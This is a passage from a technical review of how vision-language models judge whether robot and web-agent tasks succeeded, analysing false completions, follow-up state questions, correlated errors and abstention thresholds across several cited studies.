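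*Task Success Prediction for Open-Vocabulary Manipulation Based on Multi-Level Aligned Representations* (Goko, Kambara and colleagues, 2024) reports a case with even less visual support. The instruction was "pick apple from white bowl", but neither the apple nor the bowl appears in the pictures taken before and after the attempt. Every existing model tested, including GPT-4V and Gemini 1.0 Pro, predicted success. This is a single example with old models, but their answers can only have come from the instruction or from a general tendency to say yes.

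### Whether outside evidence corrects the model

The simulated detector result raised the average score on edited pictures from 56% to 66% when it came before the first answer, and to 64% when it came after. Guo and colleagues conclude that the models are "deep-down convinced the missing object is actually there". That conclusion is too strong, because real detectors often miss things. At its default setting, OWLv2 found the part in only 47% of the original pictures, and it correctly found nothing in 84% of the edited ones. If half of all pictures lacked the part, a "not found" from OWLv2 would be right only 61% of the time. It is therefore reasonable for a model to discount such a result unless it has been told that this detector is better, and Guo and colleagues don't report doing that.

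They also see confirmation bias in the runs where the result came second. If models defended their first answers, late evidence should help less than early evidence. It helped less for five of the ten models and more for four, and the timing made no difference for GPT-5.2. Qwen 3.5 Plus went from 48% to 74% when the evidence came late. So a wrong first answer doesn't always make a model harder to correct, which is encouraging for re-questioning.

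Giving models tools to examine the picture more closely helped less. Three models could crop the picture, adjust its brightness and contrast, or reduce it to black and white. Gemini 3 Flash rose from 70% to 75% and Qwen 3.5 Flash from 47% to 52%, a gain of five or six pictures each, while Qwen 3.5 Plus stayed at 48%. In the case of the plane, the model cropped the right region and the result clearly showed that the stabiliser was missing, but the model concluded that it had been "cropped out". The stabiliser's size in the original picture therefore doesn't explain this error.

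### Small details, hidden details and conflicting views

Goko and colleagues provide the only count of errors by cause. They trained a predictor to compare images taken before and after an attempt. Its input combined image features with captions written by InstructBLIP, an older vision-language model. The predictor misjudged 183 of 1,000 test attempts, and 114 of these errors were false completions. The team then sorted 100 randomly chosen errors by cause.

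| Main cause | Errors |
|---|---|
| Misread the scene or the instruction | 63 |
| Target more than half hidden or out of frame | 14 |
| Caption missing | 11 |
| Ambiguous instruction | 8 |
| Unsuitable recording | 4 |

By this count, hidden targets explain about one error in seven, and misreading explains most of the rest. In one false completion, the robot was told to move an apple close to a red can but moved it close to a red mug. Goko and colleagues suspect that the predictor relied on colour alone.

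The count is a rough guide at best, because it mixes false completions with missed successes and describes only one specially trained predictor. The data also make misreading a more likely cause of error. About 44% of the failures in the original collection were successes that the team had paired with a different, randomly chosen instruction. Spotting such a mismatch requires understanding the instruction and rarely depends on a small detail. A collection of near-misses would probably show more errors from details that are hard to see.

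Goko and colleagues also trained versions of the predictor on only part of the input. The version trained on captions alone was 61.8% accurate. The version trained on only the basic image features, which record properties such as shape and colour, reached 80.4%, almost the same as the full version's 80.8%. The images therefore held useful evidence that the captions left out or got wrong. For example, in one attempt to open a drawer, the caption of the first picture said that the drawer was already open. When a model misses a detail that seems too small to see, it may have lost that detail while putting the picture into words.

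Some of the predictor's advantage came from familiar scenes, since its accuracy fell to 60% on pictures from a different robot. People judged the same pictures correctly only 79% of the time, so roughly a fifth of the attempts may be hard for anyone to judge from these views.

Judges of software agents also misread small details. In one failed web task described by Andrade and colleagues, both the agent and the judge miscounted the objects in an image. In another, the judge detected that the agent had never submitted a comment but missed that it had miscounted some red keys and was writing in the wrong place. To detect that the agent was writing in the wrong place, the judge would have needed to identify which small button it had clicked. Drawing a numbered box around every clickable element increased the share of failed web attempts that the judge caught only from 44% to 47%.

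Navasardyan and colleagues cropped robot recordings to enlarge the decisive region, and their strongest detector gained only about two points on average. This suggests that the region's small size is not the main problem on these recordings. The result provides little evidence about hidden details, because a crop can't show contact on the far side of an object.

Conflicting views are a separate problem, because the evidence is available but the model doesn't combine it. The clearest example is the attempt with the grapes, where Gemma's verdict matched the one misleading camera view rather than the two that showed the grapes on the table. Gemma's answer included the claim that "black grapes are now inside the gripper jaws", although the gripper never closed. No experiment has isolated this cause. A simple test could remove the misleading view and check whether the verdict changes, or show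 each view separately and count how often the model's overall verdict matches the most favourable one.

### Questions that invite a yes

A question can assume something that the image contradicts. *Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Modality Conflict* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking "What color is the ball?" about a picture of a surfing dog with no ball in it. The team used a language model to rewrite questions about ordinary photographs so that they mentioned a false object, attribute or relationship, and people checked the results. On 2,000 test questions, GPT-4o answered as if the false premise were true 57% to 59% of the time, depending on which model graded the answers. LLaVA-v1.5-7B, a small open model, did so at least 84% of the time.

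The models did best with false objects and worst with false relationships, such as a cat said to be on the table when it is on the floor. This matters for success detection because completion usually depends on a relationship, such as the apple being in the bowl.

Zhang and colleagues also asked the models to check, before answering, that the image contained what the question mentioned. This didn't help GPT-4o. It lowered the error rate from 67% to 50% for LLaVA-NeXT-7B and from 48% to 37% for Qwen2-VL-7B, but raised it from 41% to 60% for the smaller Qwen2-VL-2B. These models all date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates are probably out of date.

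The study doesn't include a neutral question about the same detail, such as "Is there a ball?", so a wrong answer could come from the question's premise or from a misreading of the picture. The usual success question, such as "Did the robot put the cup on the shelf?", is also less leading than the study's questions because the model can answer no. "Which shelf did the robot put the cup on?" assumes that the robot succeeded, so people who write follow-up questions should avoid that kind of wording.

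Andrade and colleagues' results suggest that neutral wording isn't enough to prevent false approvals. They told the judge not to assume that the agent's work was correct or incorrect, but it still approved about half of the failed web attempts. When they offered an "uncertain" option, judges rarely chose it, even in ambiguous cases.

### Success as the default

Navasardyan and colleagues think that Gemma assumes success unless failure is proved. The right doubt often appears in its reasoning, but it scores the attempt as a success anyway. Its reasoning about a failed attempt to stack objects ends with "Is there any reason to believe it failed? No." When a robot failed by leaving a toy at the opening of a drawer, Gemma questioned whether the toy was really inside but never settled the matter. Gemma also judged a bolt to be inserted when the robot had carried it to the hole and turned it only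 halfway. It even passed attempts that couldn't have worked, because the bowl was upside down throughout or a knife lay across the opening.

These cases come from a biased sample. The team read the reasoning behind wrong verdicts, and when a model wrongly passes a failed attempt, its reasoning has to end in "success", so any doubt along the way will look like one the model overrode. The model may raise similar doubts about successful attempts and dismiss them correctly. Testing whether it dismisses doubts too easily would require comparing how often it does so on failed and successful attempts. The explanation also fits poorly with Gemma's overall record, since most of its errors seem to be successes that it judged as failures.

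Andrade and colleagues have better evidence because they changed the procedure and measured the result. They first gave the judge only the instruction and the opening screenshot, and had it describe how such a task is usually done. The same model then judged the full attempt with that description available, and it caught many more failures. The model evidently had the relevant knowledge but didn't use it when it judged attempts without first writing a description. One plausible reason is that, unless the model has already set a standard for success, it takes its standard from the attempt itself when the attempt looks competent.

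### Whether more reasoning helps

Navasardyan and colleagues state in their abstract that "increasing reasoning effort does not alleviate this bias". Their evidence is that Gemma wrote more when it was wrong, averaging 1,868 characters against 1,464 when it was right. But they did not increase the effort on the same attempts to see whether the verdicts changed. Hard cases probably cause both longer reasoning and more errors. The averages also cover all of Gemma's errors, including successes judged as failures, so they are weak evidence about false completions in particular.

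The paper incidentally allows a comparison between two versions of Qwen3-VL-8B, one that reasons at length before answering and one that doesn't. The reasoning version has a mean balanced accuracy of 0.69 in the main test, and the other version has 0.675 in the fine-tuning study. The two versions had different training and may have had different prompts, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that reasoning helps slightly at most.

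Guo and colleagues tested this directly by asking GPT-5.2 the missing-part questions at five levels of reasoning effort. The table shows its answers on the edited pictures as percentages.

| Reasoning effort | "Not visible" (correct) | "Hard to see" | "Clearly visible" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.3 | 8.5 | 26.3 |
| Low | 66.1 | 8.5 | 25.4 |
| Medium | 60.2 | 12.7 | 27.1 |
| High | 57.6 | 14.4 | 28.0 |
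| Extra high | 57.6 | 22.0 | 20.3 |

Raising effort from low to extra high didn't help and may have hurt, though the drop could be chance (p = 0.174). A sample of 118 pictures is too small to show that effort doesn't matter, although Guo and colleagues say the lack of significance strengthens their case for that. A rough 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a loss of 21 points to a gain of 4, so a large benefit is unlikely for this model and task, but a substantial loss is possible. The model also seems to have become less confident, since most of the shift was towards "hard to see".

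In Andrade and colleagues' direct test on software agents, by contrast, extended thinking cut false approvals by 8 to 10 percentage points. The kind of error may explain the difference. A web agent often fails by skipping a step, such as sorting products by price, and a judge can catch this by comparing the instruction with the record of actions. But if the judge has misread a picture, further reasoning starts from the same misreading. Nobody has tested this explanation, and nobody has directly tested added reasoning effort on recordings of failed robot attempts.

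### Robot policies that follow their joints instead of the camera

A related error occurs in the policies that control robots. A vision-language-action model turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements, and it usually also receives readings from the robot's joints and gripper. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReViP*, tested whether these readings can override the camera images in π0, a widely used model of this kind. A real arm running π0 had to pick up a cup and place it elsewhere, but they made the gripper close too early, near the cup. The readings then suggested a successful grasp, while the cameras showed that the gripper wasn't holding the cup.

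In 46 of 50 trials, the robot carried on to the goal without the cup. When the team replaced the readings with zeros, it did so in only 17 of 50 trials and went back for the cup in the other 33. This is the clearest evidence for any cause in this section, because the team changed one input and measured the effect on behaviour. The readings aren't the whole explanation, since the robot still carried on without the cup in those 17 trials. Removing the readings also lowered the success rate in normal use from 70% to 40%.

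Li and colleagues call this behaviour false completion because they infer from π0's movements that it is acting as if the grasp had worked. π0 never outputs a judgement about whether the grasp worked, so the experiment doesn't show that a vision-language model asked to judge the same scene would make the same mistake.

Their remedy suggests that it often wouldn't. They had a separate vision-language model describe the state of the task from the current images, for example "Cream cheese is not grasped by the robot arm", and fed its internal representation of that description into the policy. On eight simulated tasks with dropped, swapped or relocated objects, this raised the average success rate from 36% to 59% with a describing model of only three billion parameters. On a real arm, in two tasks where the object fell partway through, π0 succeeded in 7 of 20 trials and the modified policy in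 15.

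## What a second question can correct, in theory

Suppose a recipe step is "In a bowl, add the cut cherry tomatoes", and a model has to judge from a picture whether the cook has finished it. A follow-up question could be "Are there tomatoes in the bowl?" If there are none, the step isn't finished, but if there are some, it may still be unfinished because more tomatoes could be outside the bowl. The example comes from *Transparent and Coherent Procedural Mistake Detection* (Storks, Bar-Yossef and colleagues, 2024), in which models checked people's work by asking and answering yes-or-no questions about a single video frame.

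Having tomatoes in the bowl is necessary for the step to succeed, so a correct "no" shows that it hasn't succeeded. A correct "yes" rules out only one way of failing. Yes answers confirm success only if the conditions are jointly sufficient, meaning that the step must have succeeded if all of them hold. "Are all the cut tomatoes in the bowl?" tests a condition that is closer to sufficient, but it is almost the same as the original question and just as hard to answer.

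State questions are therefore better at overturning a wrong "done" than at proving a right one. They work only if the condition they check is necessary for the task. "Has the gripper let go of the cup?" is a good check for putting a cup on a shelf, but for "pick up the cup" it would reject every success.

Storks and colleagues quantify this difference. They define a question's relevance as the gap between the probability of success after a "yes" and after a "no". An answer's informativeness is one minus the entropy, in bits, of the probability of success after that answer, so an answer that leaves a 50% chance of success scores zero. If a "yes" about the tomatoes left a 70% chance of success and a "no" left 2%, the question's relevance would be 0.68. The informativeness would be 0.12 bits for the "yes" and 0.86 bits for the "no". A language model estimates these probabilities from the text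 of the questions and answers alone, so a confident misreading of the picture can still score as informative.

### A worked example

A hypothetical detector judges 100 attempts, of which 40 succeeded. Its success recall is 0.90 and its false-positive rate is 0.35, close to the estimate for Gemini 3 Flash on FailBench. It marks 36 successes and 21 failures as "done", so 21 of its 57 "done" verdicts are wrong.

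The developer adds a state question and accepts an attempt only if the model answers "yes" to both questions. Medical statisticians call this the AND rule, or "believe the negative" (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024, *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*). Suppose the model answers "yes" to the state question on 95% of successes and 40% of failures. If the two answers are independent among successes and among failures, the acceptance rates multiply, as *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* (Böttcher, D’Orsogna and Chou, 2025) shows for medical tests. The detector then accepts 36 × 0.95 = 34.2 successes and 21 × 0.40 = 8.4 failures. If the model instead answers "yes" to the state question on every failure it wrongly accepted before, all 21 false completions remain and the only effect is to lose true successes.

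| | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | "Done" verdicts that are right | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First question only | 36 | 21 | 63% | 0.78 |
| Both questions, independent errors | 34.2 | 8.4 | 80% | 0.86 |
| Both questions, every error repeated | 34.2 | 21 | 62% | 0.75 |

The state question is equally accurate in the last two rows. It gets a "yes" on 24 of the 60 failures in both, but in the last row those 24 include all 21 that the detector had already wrongly accepted. Testing the state question by itself therefore can't show whether it will help. The developer has to count how many of the failures that passed the first question also pass the second.

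### The break-even condition

Let r be the chance of a second "yes" after a first "yes" on a failed attempt, and s the same chance on a successful one. Adding the question lowers success recall from 0.90 to 0.90s and the false-positive rate from 0.35 to 0.35r. Balanced accuracy changes by half of

0.35(1 − r) − 0.90(1 − s).

The question helps only if the first term is larger than the second. With s = 0.95, the second term is 0.045, so r must be below about 0.87. In the example, the question must correct at least 3 of the 21 false completions.

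That target is easy to meet mainly because the detector is poor. Suppose a better one has a success recall of 0.95 and a false-positive rate of 0.05, roughly what the best recent models achieve on easy robot recordings. The same question, with s = 0.95, would have to push r below 0.05, which means catching more than 95% of the remaining false completions. Those are probably the hardest ones to catch, so a state question that improves a weak detector could easily make a strong one worse.

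The break-even point also depends on what the verdict is for. A developer who filters training data may care most about the share of accepted attempts that really succeeded, which rises whenever r is below s. With r = 0.90 and s = 0.95, that share rises slightly even though balanced accuracy falls. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves a similar condition for majority votes over repeated checks. When there are many candidate answers, the extra checks lower the precision of the accepted ones exactly when they multiply false acceptances by a larger factor than true acceptances.

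If a false completion is known to be c times as harmful as a missed success, the second question reduces the total harm from errors in the example when 21c(1 − r) exceeds 36(1 − s). With s = 0.95 and c = 5, this holds for any r below about 0.98.

### Errors that repeat

Fanshawe and colleagues give a real example of r from medicine. They analysed repeated stool tests for bowel cancer in 1,299 patients who didn't have it. The first test was wrongly positive for 129 patients, and the second was also positive for 63 of them, so r was 0.49. If the errors had been independent, only about 11 patients would have tested positive twice. Presumably some patients had another source of bleeding that made both tests positive. A misleading camera angle could similarly cause a vision-language model to answer both questions wrongly.

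Language models repeat their errors even more when the question stays the same. Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 approve-or-reject votes from 28 models for *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*. The tasks, such as fact-checking and code review, involved only text. When the same model answered the same question again with some randomness, the median correlation between its errors was 1.00, and a majority vote of three barely reduced the losses. The correlation between models from different families averaged about 0.6.

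A state question should do better than a plain repeat because it asks something different. In Li and Hai's statistical model, an error correlation of 0.6 would leave about 14 of the 21 false completions in the worked example, along with 35 true ones. Balanced accuracy would be 0.82, roughly halfway between the values with no second question and with an independent one. The correlation could be higher than 0.6 when the same vision-language model answers both questions about the same picture.

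Changing the wording or the approach may not be enough. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) tested this on competition mathematics by giving each attempt a different reasoning strategy, and it didn't solve the problem. The paper uses a standard formula in which N correlated votes are worth N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the average correlation between errors. At ρ = 0.3, eight attempts are worth 2.6 independent votes, and no number of attempts is worth more than 3.3. Using several models has similar limits. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine language models was worth about two independent judges, and the best single judge beat every way of combining them on three of four datasets.

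Majority voting does little when the model's most frequent answer is wrong, as in Andrade and colleagues' test on web agents. If a particular failed attempt gets a "yes" 60% of the time and the votes are independent, the majority of three votes will be "yes" 65% of the time. Requiring all three votes to be "yes" would cut this to 22%, but it would also reject more successful attempts.

### The cost of many questions

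A developer might try to cover every way of failing by asking about five conditions. If the model answers each question correctly on 95% of successes, and its errors are independent, 0.95⁵, or 77%, of the successes that passed the first question also pass all five. The table continues the invented example, in which each added question gets a "yes" on 95% of successes and, if errors are independent, on 40% of failures.

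| State questions added | Successes accepted | Failures accepted, independent errors | Balanced accuracy, independent errors | Balanced accuracy, every false "yes" repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36 | 21 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 34.2 | 8.4 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 32.5 | 3.4 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 30.9 | 1.3 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 27.9 | 0.2 | 0.85 | 0.67 |

Even if the questions' errors are fully independent, balanced accuracy peaks at two questions. After two questions, so few false completions remain that most of the attempts a third question rejects are successes. Correlated errors on successes would reduce this loss, because several questions would reject the same few successful attempts.

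Accepting attempts with at least four yeses out of five keeps more successes than requiring all five. In the independent case, it keeps 98% of the successes that passed the first question and only 9% of the failures. But this rule treats a single "no" as a probable misreading, even though every condition is necessary for success. Suppose a near-miss meets four conditions and violates the fifth, and the model answers "yes" with probability 0.95 for each of the four and 0.40 for the fifth. The attempt passes all five questions 33% of the time, but passes the four-out-of-five rule 88% of the time. A few questions about the conditions most likely to fail therefore seem better than a long checklist with some tolerance for errors.

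### Why the same picture adds no evidence

Two attempts to insert a peg can produce identical pictures even if one succeeds and the other stops a millimetre short, because the gripper can hide the gap. The model is then as likely to answer "yes" to a given question about one picture as about the other. Balanced accuracy on such pairs therefore stays at 0.50, however the questions are worded and however many the model answers.

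A second question about the same picture can't add evidence about whether the attempt succeeded. This follows from the data processing inequality. If X is the picture, Y is whether the task succeeded, and t(X) is anything computed from the picture, then I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y), where I is mutual information, a measure of how much can be learned about one variable from another. The model's answer to a second question is computed from the same picture, so it can't contain more information about the outcome than the picture does. The question can still add knowledge of the task, such as the fact that a placed cup must stand without the gripper's support.

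A second question can still help the model use information it missed the first time. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) formalizes this idea by measuring information relative to what a limited reader can do with it. For example, an encrypted message contains everything the decrypted one does, but a reader who can't break the code learns almost nothing from it. By this measure, computation can create usable information. If the gap below the peg is visible but the model never attended to it, asking "Is there a gap below the peg's head?" may help the model use it.

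*Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (2025) gives an example in which LLaVA-v1.5 wrote a long caption mentioning something that wasn't in the picture, then correctly denied it was there when asked a short yes-or-no question. The picture hadn't changed, so the error came from how the model read it or wrote about it.

A closer look doesn't fix every misreading. In *Toward More Reliable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a method that re-examines magnified parts of an image raised accuracy by 12.2 points on questions about attributes but only 5.4 points on questions about relations. The paper attributes the difference to errors of interpretation, such as mistaking walking for running.

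Another camera view does add evidence. Liang and colleagues tested five detectors that accept several synchronised views. Even when part of the task was hidden in the main view, all five performed better with two additional views than with a single clear view.

### When to abstain

If the picture is inconclusive, the model may do better to abstain. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give a rule for this in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and an error loses L points. An answer with probability p of being right scores p − (1 − p)L on average, which is positive only if p exceeds L/(1 + L). With L = 3, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

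In the worked example, one "done" is right 63% of the time, so at L = 3 the detector should abstain. Two independent yeses are right 80% of the time, which is enough for it to answer. If every error repeats on the second question, two yeses are right only 62% of the time and the detector should still abstain. The result also depends on the policy's success rate. If only 10 of the 100 attempts had succeeded, two independent yeses would be right only 40% of the time.

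In practice, abstaining means fetching another view or asking a person, which takes time and effort and so lowers the threshold somewhat. Ordinary benchmarks score an abstention as an error, which rewards guessing over abstaining.

Telling a model the penalty for a wrong answer may not make it more cautious. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) varied the stated penalty from 0.1 to 100, and the models hardly changed how often they abstained. It is probably safer for the surrounding program to apply a confidence threshold. Storks and colleagues did this for individual answers, recording "Unsure" unless the model gave its "yes" or "no" a probability above 60%.

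Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2024) tried abstention on a real robot arm in *Evaluating Uncertainty-based Failure Detection for Closed-Loop LLM Planners*. Their detector, based on LLaVA, passed uncertain cases to a person, who handled 22% to 32% of the checks. On the drawer-opening task, the model's own verdicts were 76% accurate, compared with 26% when it judged every case. Filtering out uncertain cases can't explain most of that gain. Even if the model would have misjudged every case passed to the person, removing 22% of the cases would raise accuracy only from 26% to 33%. The person's answers probably changed how the runs unfolded, leaving the model with easier cases to judge.

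A threshold also can't catch a false completion to which the model assigns high confidence. Zheng and colleagues found that the probabilities LLaVA assigned to its answers predicted errors better than the confidence it stated in words, but both measures come from the same model that may have misread the picture.

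## Experiments with questions about object state

Adding a state question to a success detector helps only if the question catches enough of the failures that the detector has judged successful, which is the break-even condition from the previous section. Several teams have built systems that ask such questions. In the experiments below, a person, a template or a planning program, rather than the judging model, fixes the questions without looking at the result.

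### Turning an instruction into a question

*Autonomous Improvement of Instruction Following Skills via Foundation Models* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2024) describes SOAR, a system in which robot arms practise tasks without supervision. GPT-4, given only the text of each instruction, turns it into a yes-or-no question about the scene. Before the attempt, CogVLM, an open vision-language model, answers the question from a picture to check whether the task still needs doing. After the attempt, CogVLM judges success from the final view. The same question often works for both checks, with success indicated by the opposite of the answer that meant the task still needed doing.

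| Instruction | State question | Task still to do | Success, if the question is reused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the green block into the brown bowl | Is the green block in the brown bowl? | No | Yes |
| Put the orange crayon on the cloth | Is the orange crayon on top of the cloth? | No | Yes |
| Move the orange crayon from the blue plate to the table | Is the orange crayon currently on the blue plate? | Yes | No |

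The third question is a good check before the attempt but a poor one afterwards, because if the crayon is on the floor or still in the gripper, the correct answer is "no" and a failed attempt passes. "Is the crayon on the table?" is not obviously better, because a model could answer yes when the crayon is on a plate on the table. A usable question would have to ask whether the crayon is lying directly on the table.

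Zhou and colleagues labelled 546 attempts by hand and found that 78.87% of the detector's verdicts were right. Recall was 1.0, so the detector missed almost no successes, but precision was 0.63, so more than a third of the attempts it accepted had failed. These figures imply about 196 successes and 350 failures, and the detector accepted about 115 of the failures. Its failure recall was therefore about 0.67 and its balanced accuracy about 0.84. That is respectable for an open model from 2023, though most of the tasks only involved moving an object into or out of a bowl or plate. Nearly all the errors were false completions, so asking about the final state didn't prevent them. The team didn't try a plain success question on the same attempts, so it is unknown whether the state question reduced false completions.

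At the same precision, about 3,700 of the 10,018 attempts marked successful in SOAR's published dataset would be failures. The robots' average success rate still rose from 28% to 57%, because the training method treats whatever state the robot reached as the goal. If a robot fails to put a block in a bowl, the policy can still learn from the attempt how to move the block to where it ended up. A policy trained to link the same attempt to the words "put the block in the bowl" would learn to respond to that instruction with actions that don't accomplish it.

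### Questions about effects and questions about the action

*Grounding Classical Task Planners via Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2023) compared questions about object state with direct questions about whether an action succeeded. The paper's system, TPVQA, uses a classical planner, which works out a sequence of actions from a formal description of each action. The description lists preconditions, which must hold before the action, and effects, which should hold after it. Handwritten templates turn these into questions. After the robot washes a plate, for example, TPVQA asks "Is the plate clean?", while a direct method would ask "Was wash plate successful?"

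The team put both kinds of question to ViLBERT, a small and very old model, without extra training on robot data. They paired each action with ten images of success and ten of failure. Only a fifth of the images were real photographs, and DALL-E generated the rest.

| Question | Clean dishes | Serve breakfast | Eat apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the preconditions met? | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Is the action possible? | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
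| Have the effects occurred? | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Was the action successful? | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.47 |

The state questions were more accurate in all six comparisons, and for most actions the direct questions did worse than guessing.

An accuracy of 0.30 is strangely low, though, because a model that always gave the same answer would score 0.50 on equal numbers of successes and failures. This could be because the team measured accuracy during simulated runs, where each action failed only 25% of the time and a model that nearly always answered "no" would score about 0.25. If so, the direct question mainly produced missed successes, and the table is weak evidence about false completions. The paper doesn't report the two kinds of error separately. "Was wash plate successful?" is also ungrammatical, which may have lowered the accuracy of a model trained on ordinary questions.

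The team then simulated complete tasks, in which the robot repeated an action until the answers suggested that the action had worked. The results appear only in a chart. TPVQA completed the most runs on all three tasks, and a version that checked only effects also did better than the methods that asked direct questions. Both direct-question methods did worse than a planner with no camera, so their checks were worse than having none.

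TPVQA repeated an action only if most of the effect questions got a "no". The researchers chose this rule because ViLBERT often gave contradictory answers, for example that an apple was both on the table and in the robot's hand. But like the four-out-of-five rule in the previous section, a majority rule can override the one correct "no" that reveals a failure.

Effect questions had a much smaller advantage with a better model. In *DKPROMPT*, Zhang, Altaweel and colleagues (2024) tested a successor to TPVQA with GPT-4 on five simulated household tasks, such as boiling water in a microwave. The table adds up the runs from all five tasks.

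| What the robot asked | Runs completed | Average of the five task rates |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21 of 131 | 17.1% |
| "Did the robot successfully…?" after each action | 51 of 98 | 51.8% |
| Effect questions after each action | 51 of 101 | 53.0% |
| Direct questions before and after each action | 51 of 96 | 54.0% |
| Precondition and effect questions | 67 of 101 | 66.5% |

When the robot checked only after acting, effect questions and the direct question did equally well. Across all runs combined, the full system did 13 percentage points better than direct questions asked at the same two moments, but this difference falls just short of the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance (p ≈ 0.06).

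Even if the gap is real, it may come from more informative answers rather than better verdicts. If GPT-4 answers that the cabinet is closed, the planner can correct that fact and plan to reopen the cabinet. An answer that the action failed gives the planner much less information. DKPROMPT also avoided some of the hardest questions. The simulator reported whether an object was in the robot's hand, and the system assumed that taps and switches had worked. When GPT-4 was unsure, it could answer "skip", and the planner then kept its assumption that the action had succeeded.

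### Three prompts and three measures of confidence

Zheng and colleagues developed KnowLoop, a system in which a robot asks a person for help when its detector is uncertain. They first tested the detector on 142 still images they had collected from five tasks, 72 showing success and 70 showing failure. The tasks were placing a mouse on a notebook, a sponge in a drawer and a smartphone on the drawer, and opening and closing the drawer.

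Zheng and colleagues wrote three prompts. The first describes the state expected after the action and asks whether the image satisfies it. The second asks the model to analyse the spatial relations between the objects before it answers the same question. The third lists the steps of the plan and asks which should come next. If the model picks the step after the one just attempted, the program infers that the attempted step succeeded. The paper calls the first two prompts "direct", but both ask about a described state. None of the three simply asks whether the task succeeded, so the experiment can't show whether a question about state works better than that plain question.

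They also compared three measures of confidence: the probability the model assigned to its answer, the entropy of its probabilities over the possible answers, and a percentage the model stated in words. They ran this comparison only on LLaVA, because GPT-4V's interface didn't provide probabilities.

In the table, the threshold score is the model's average accuracy as the program raises the confidence it requires. The ranking score is the model's average accuracy as the program discards more of the least confident answers.

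| LLaVA's result | Expected state | Spatial relations first | Next action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 57.5% | 66.0% | 29.2% |
| Threshold score, answer probability | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Threshold score, entropy | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.49 |
| Ranking score, answer probability | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| Ranking score, entropy | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| Tests that produced a stated confidence | 46.2% | 68.9% | 58.5% |
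| Accuracy with stated confidence | 57.1% | 59.0% | 3.2% |
| Ranking score, stated confidence | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.04 |

The prompt to analyse spatial relations first gave the best result in every row but one. The team seems to have scored only 106 images, because none of the three accuracies in the first row is possible with 142, but all of them fit 106, as 61, 70 and 31 correct answers. On that count, the best prompt beat the plain state question by nine images, which could be chance. For the robot trials, the team chose the plain state question with entropy, the only combination in which that question did best.

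The next-action prompt did much worse than always giving the same answer, which would score about 50%. It probably tests how well the model understands the plan as much as how well it reads the picture, and any unexpected choice counts as a failed attempt. Stated confidence was also nearly useless, since LLaVA often failed to give a figure. The other two measures, probability and entropy, performed about equally well. With only two possible answers, they rank the model's answers in the same order, which explains the identical ranking scores for the first two prompts.

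GPT-4V appears only in the robot trials, on three similar tasks. Its verdicts were right 34% to 38% of the time, compared with 58%, 58% and 26% for LLaVA. The robot completed 10% to 40% of its runs with GPT-4V, 10% to 50% with LLaVA, and 70% to 80% with LLaVA and human help. The verdict accuracies aren't comparable with those on the still images, because a verdict of "failed" sent the robot back to the first step, which led to more checks. Zheng and colleagues don't report how many wrong verdicts were false completions in either setting.

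### Asking whether the can is in the bin

The state-question approach is still in use. In *Make Your VLA More Robust Without More Data By Interleaving Motion Planning* (June 2026), Choe, Sangeetha and colleagues built a simulated household robot that switches between two controllers. A motion planner drives it around the house, and a vision-language-action model moves its arms. The robot has to detect when the arms have finished so that it can switch back to driving.

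A language model plans the task and attaches a completion criterion to each step. The criterion describes a state of the world, such as "the can is in the trash", rather than the robot's action, such as "the robot placed the can". Choe and colleagues reason that one image can confirm the state but not the action. Gemini 2.5 Flash receives the criterion with an instruction to be strict and say yes only when confident.

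Two other design choices are meant to reduce false completions. The robot checks only the last step before it drives away, so it never asks about intermediate states such as holding the can. It also asks only when its gripper or arm has just signaled an event, such as the gripper releasing an object.

Choe and colleagues tested only the last of these choices separately. On 12 tasks, they replaced the gripper and arm signals with a check every ten seconds. The average share of goal conditions that the robot achieved fell from 0.29 to about 0.16, barely above the 0.14 that the arm-and-body model achieved alone. Both versions used state-based wording, so the wording alone wasn't enough to prevent the drop. With frequent checks, a single wrong yes sends the robot away too early. Wrong noes also became a problem, because the robot then never switched back to the motion planner.

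The comparison doesn't isolate timing either. In the paper's illustrated example, the ten-second check sent the model images from all three cameras, and the model judged that the robot had picked up a bin, though its gripper hadn't yet closed. The bin was visible from the head camera. The gripper's closing triggered the later check, which used only the camera on the relevant wrist and gave the right answer. The better view may have helped as much as the later timing. The team also didn't compare "the can is in the trash" with "the robot placed the can" on the same images, so the claim that the first wording is more reliable is plausible but untested.

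### How reliable the individual answers are

A state question is useful only if the model can answer it, and accuracy varies widely between questions. *SkillWrapper* (2025) tested how accurately a model classified the six kinds of fact that the planner relied on in experiments with a Franka robot arm. The model was perfect on four kinds but only 60% accurate on the other two. The paper also found that one wrong answer could ruin a plan.

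The facts that matter most for judging completion may be among the hard ones to detect. *Guardian* (2025), which describes one of the fine-tuned detectors in FailBench, reports that the detector caught 96% of attempts that made no progress and 86% of those in which the gripper didn't close. It caught only 61% of attempts that left the right object in the wrong state or place, which are the failures that state questions target. The detector wasn't asked separate state questions. Focused questions might have caught more of these failures, but they can't help if the model can't detect that the object's final position is wrong.

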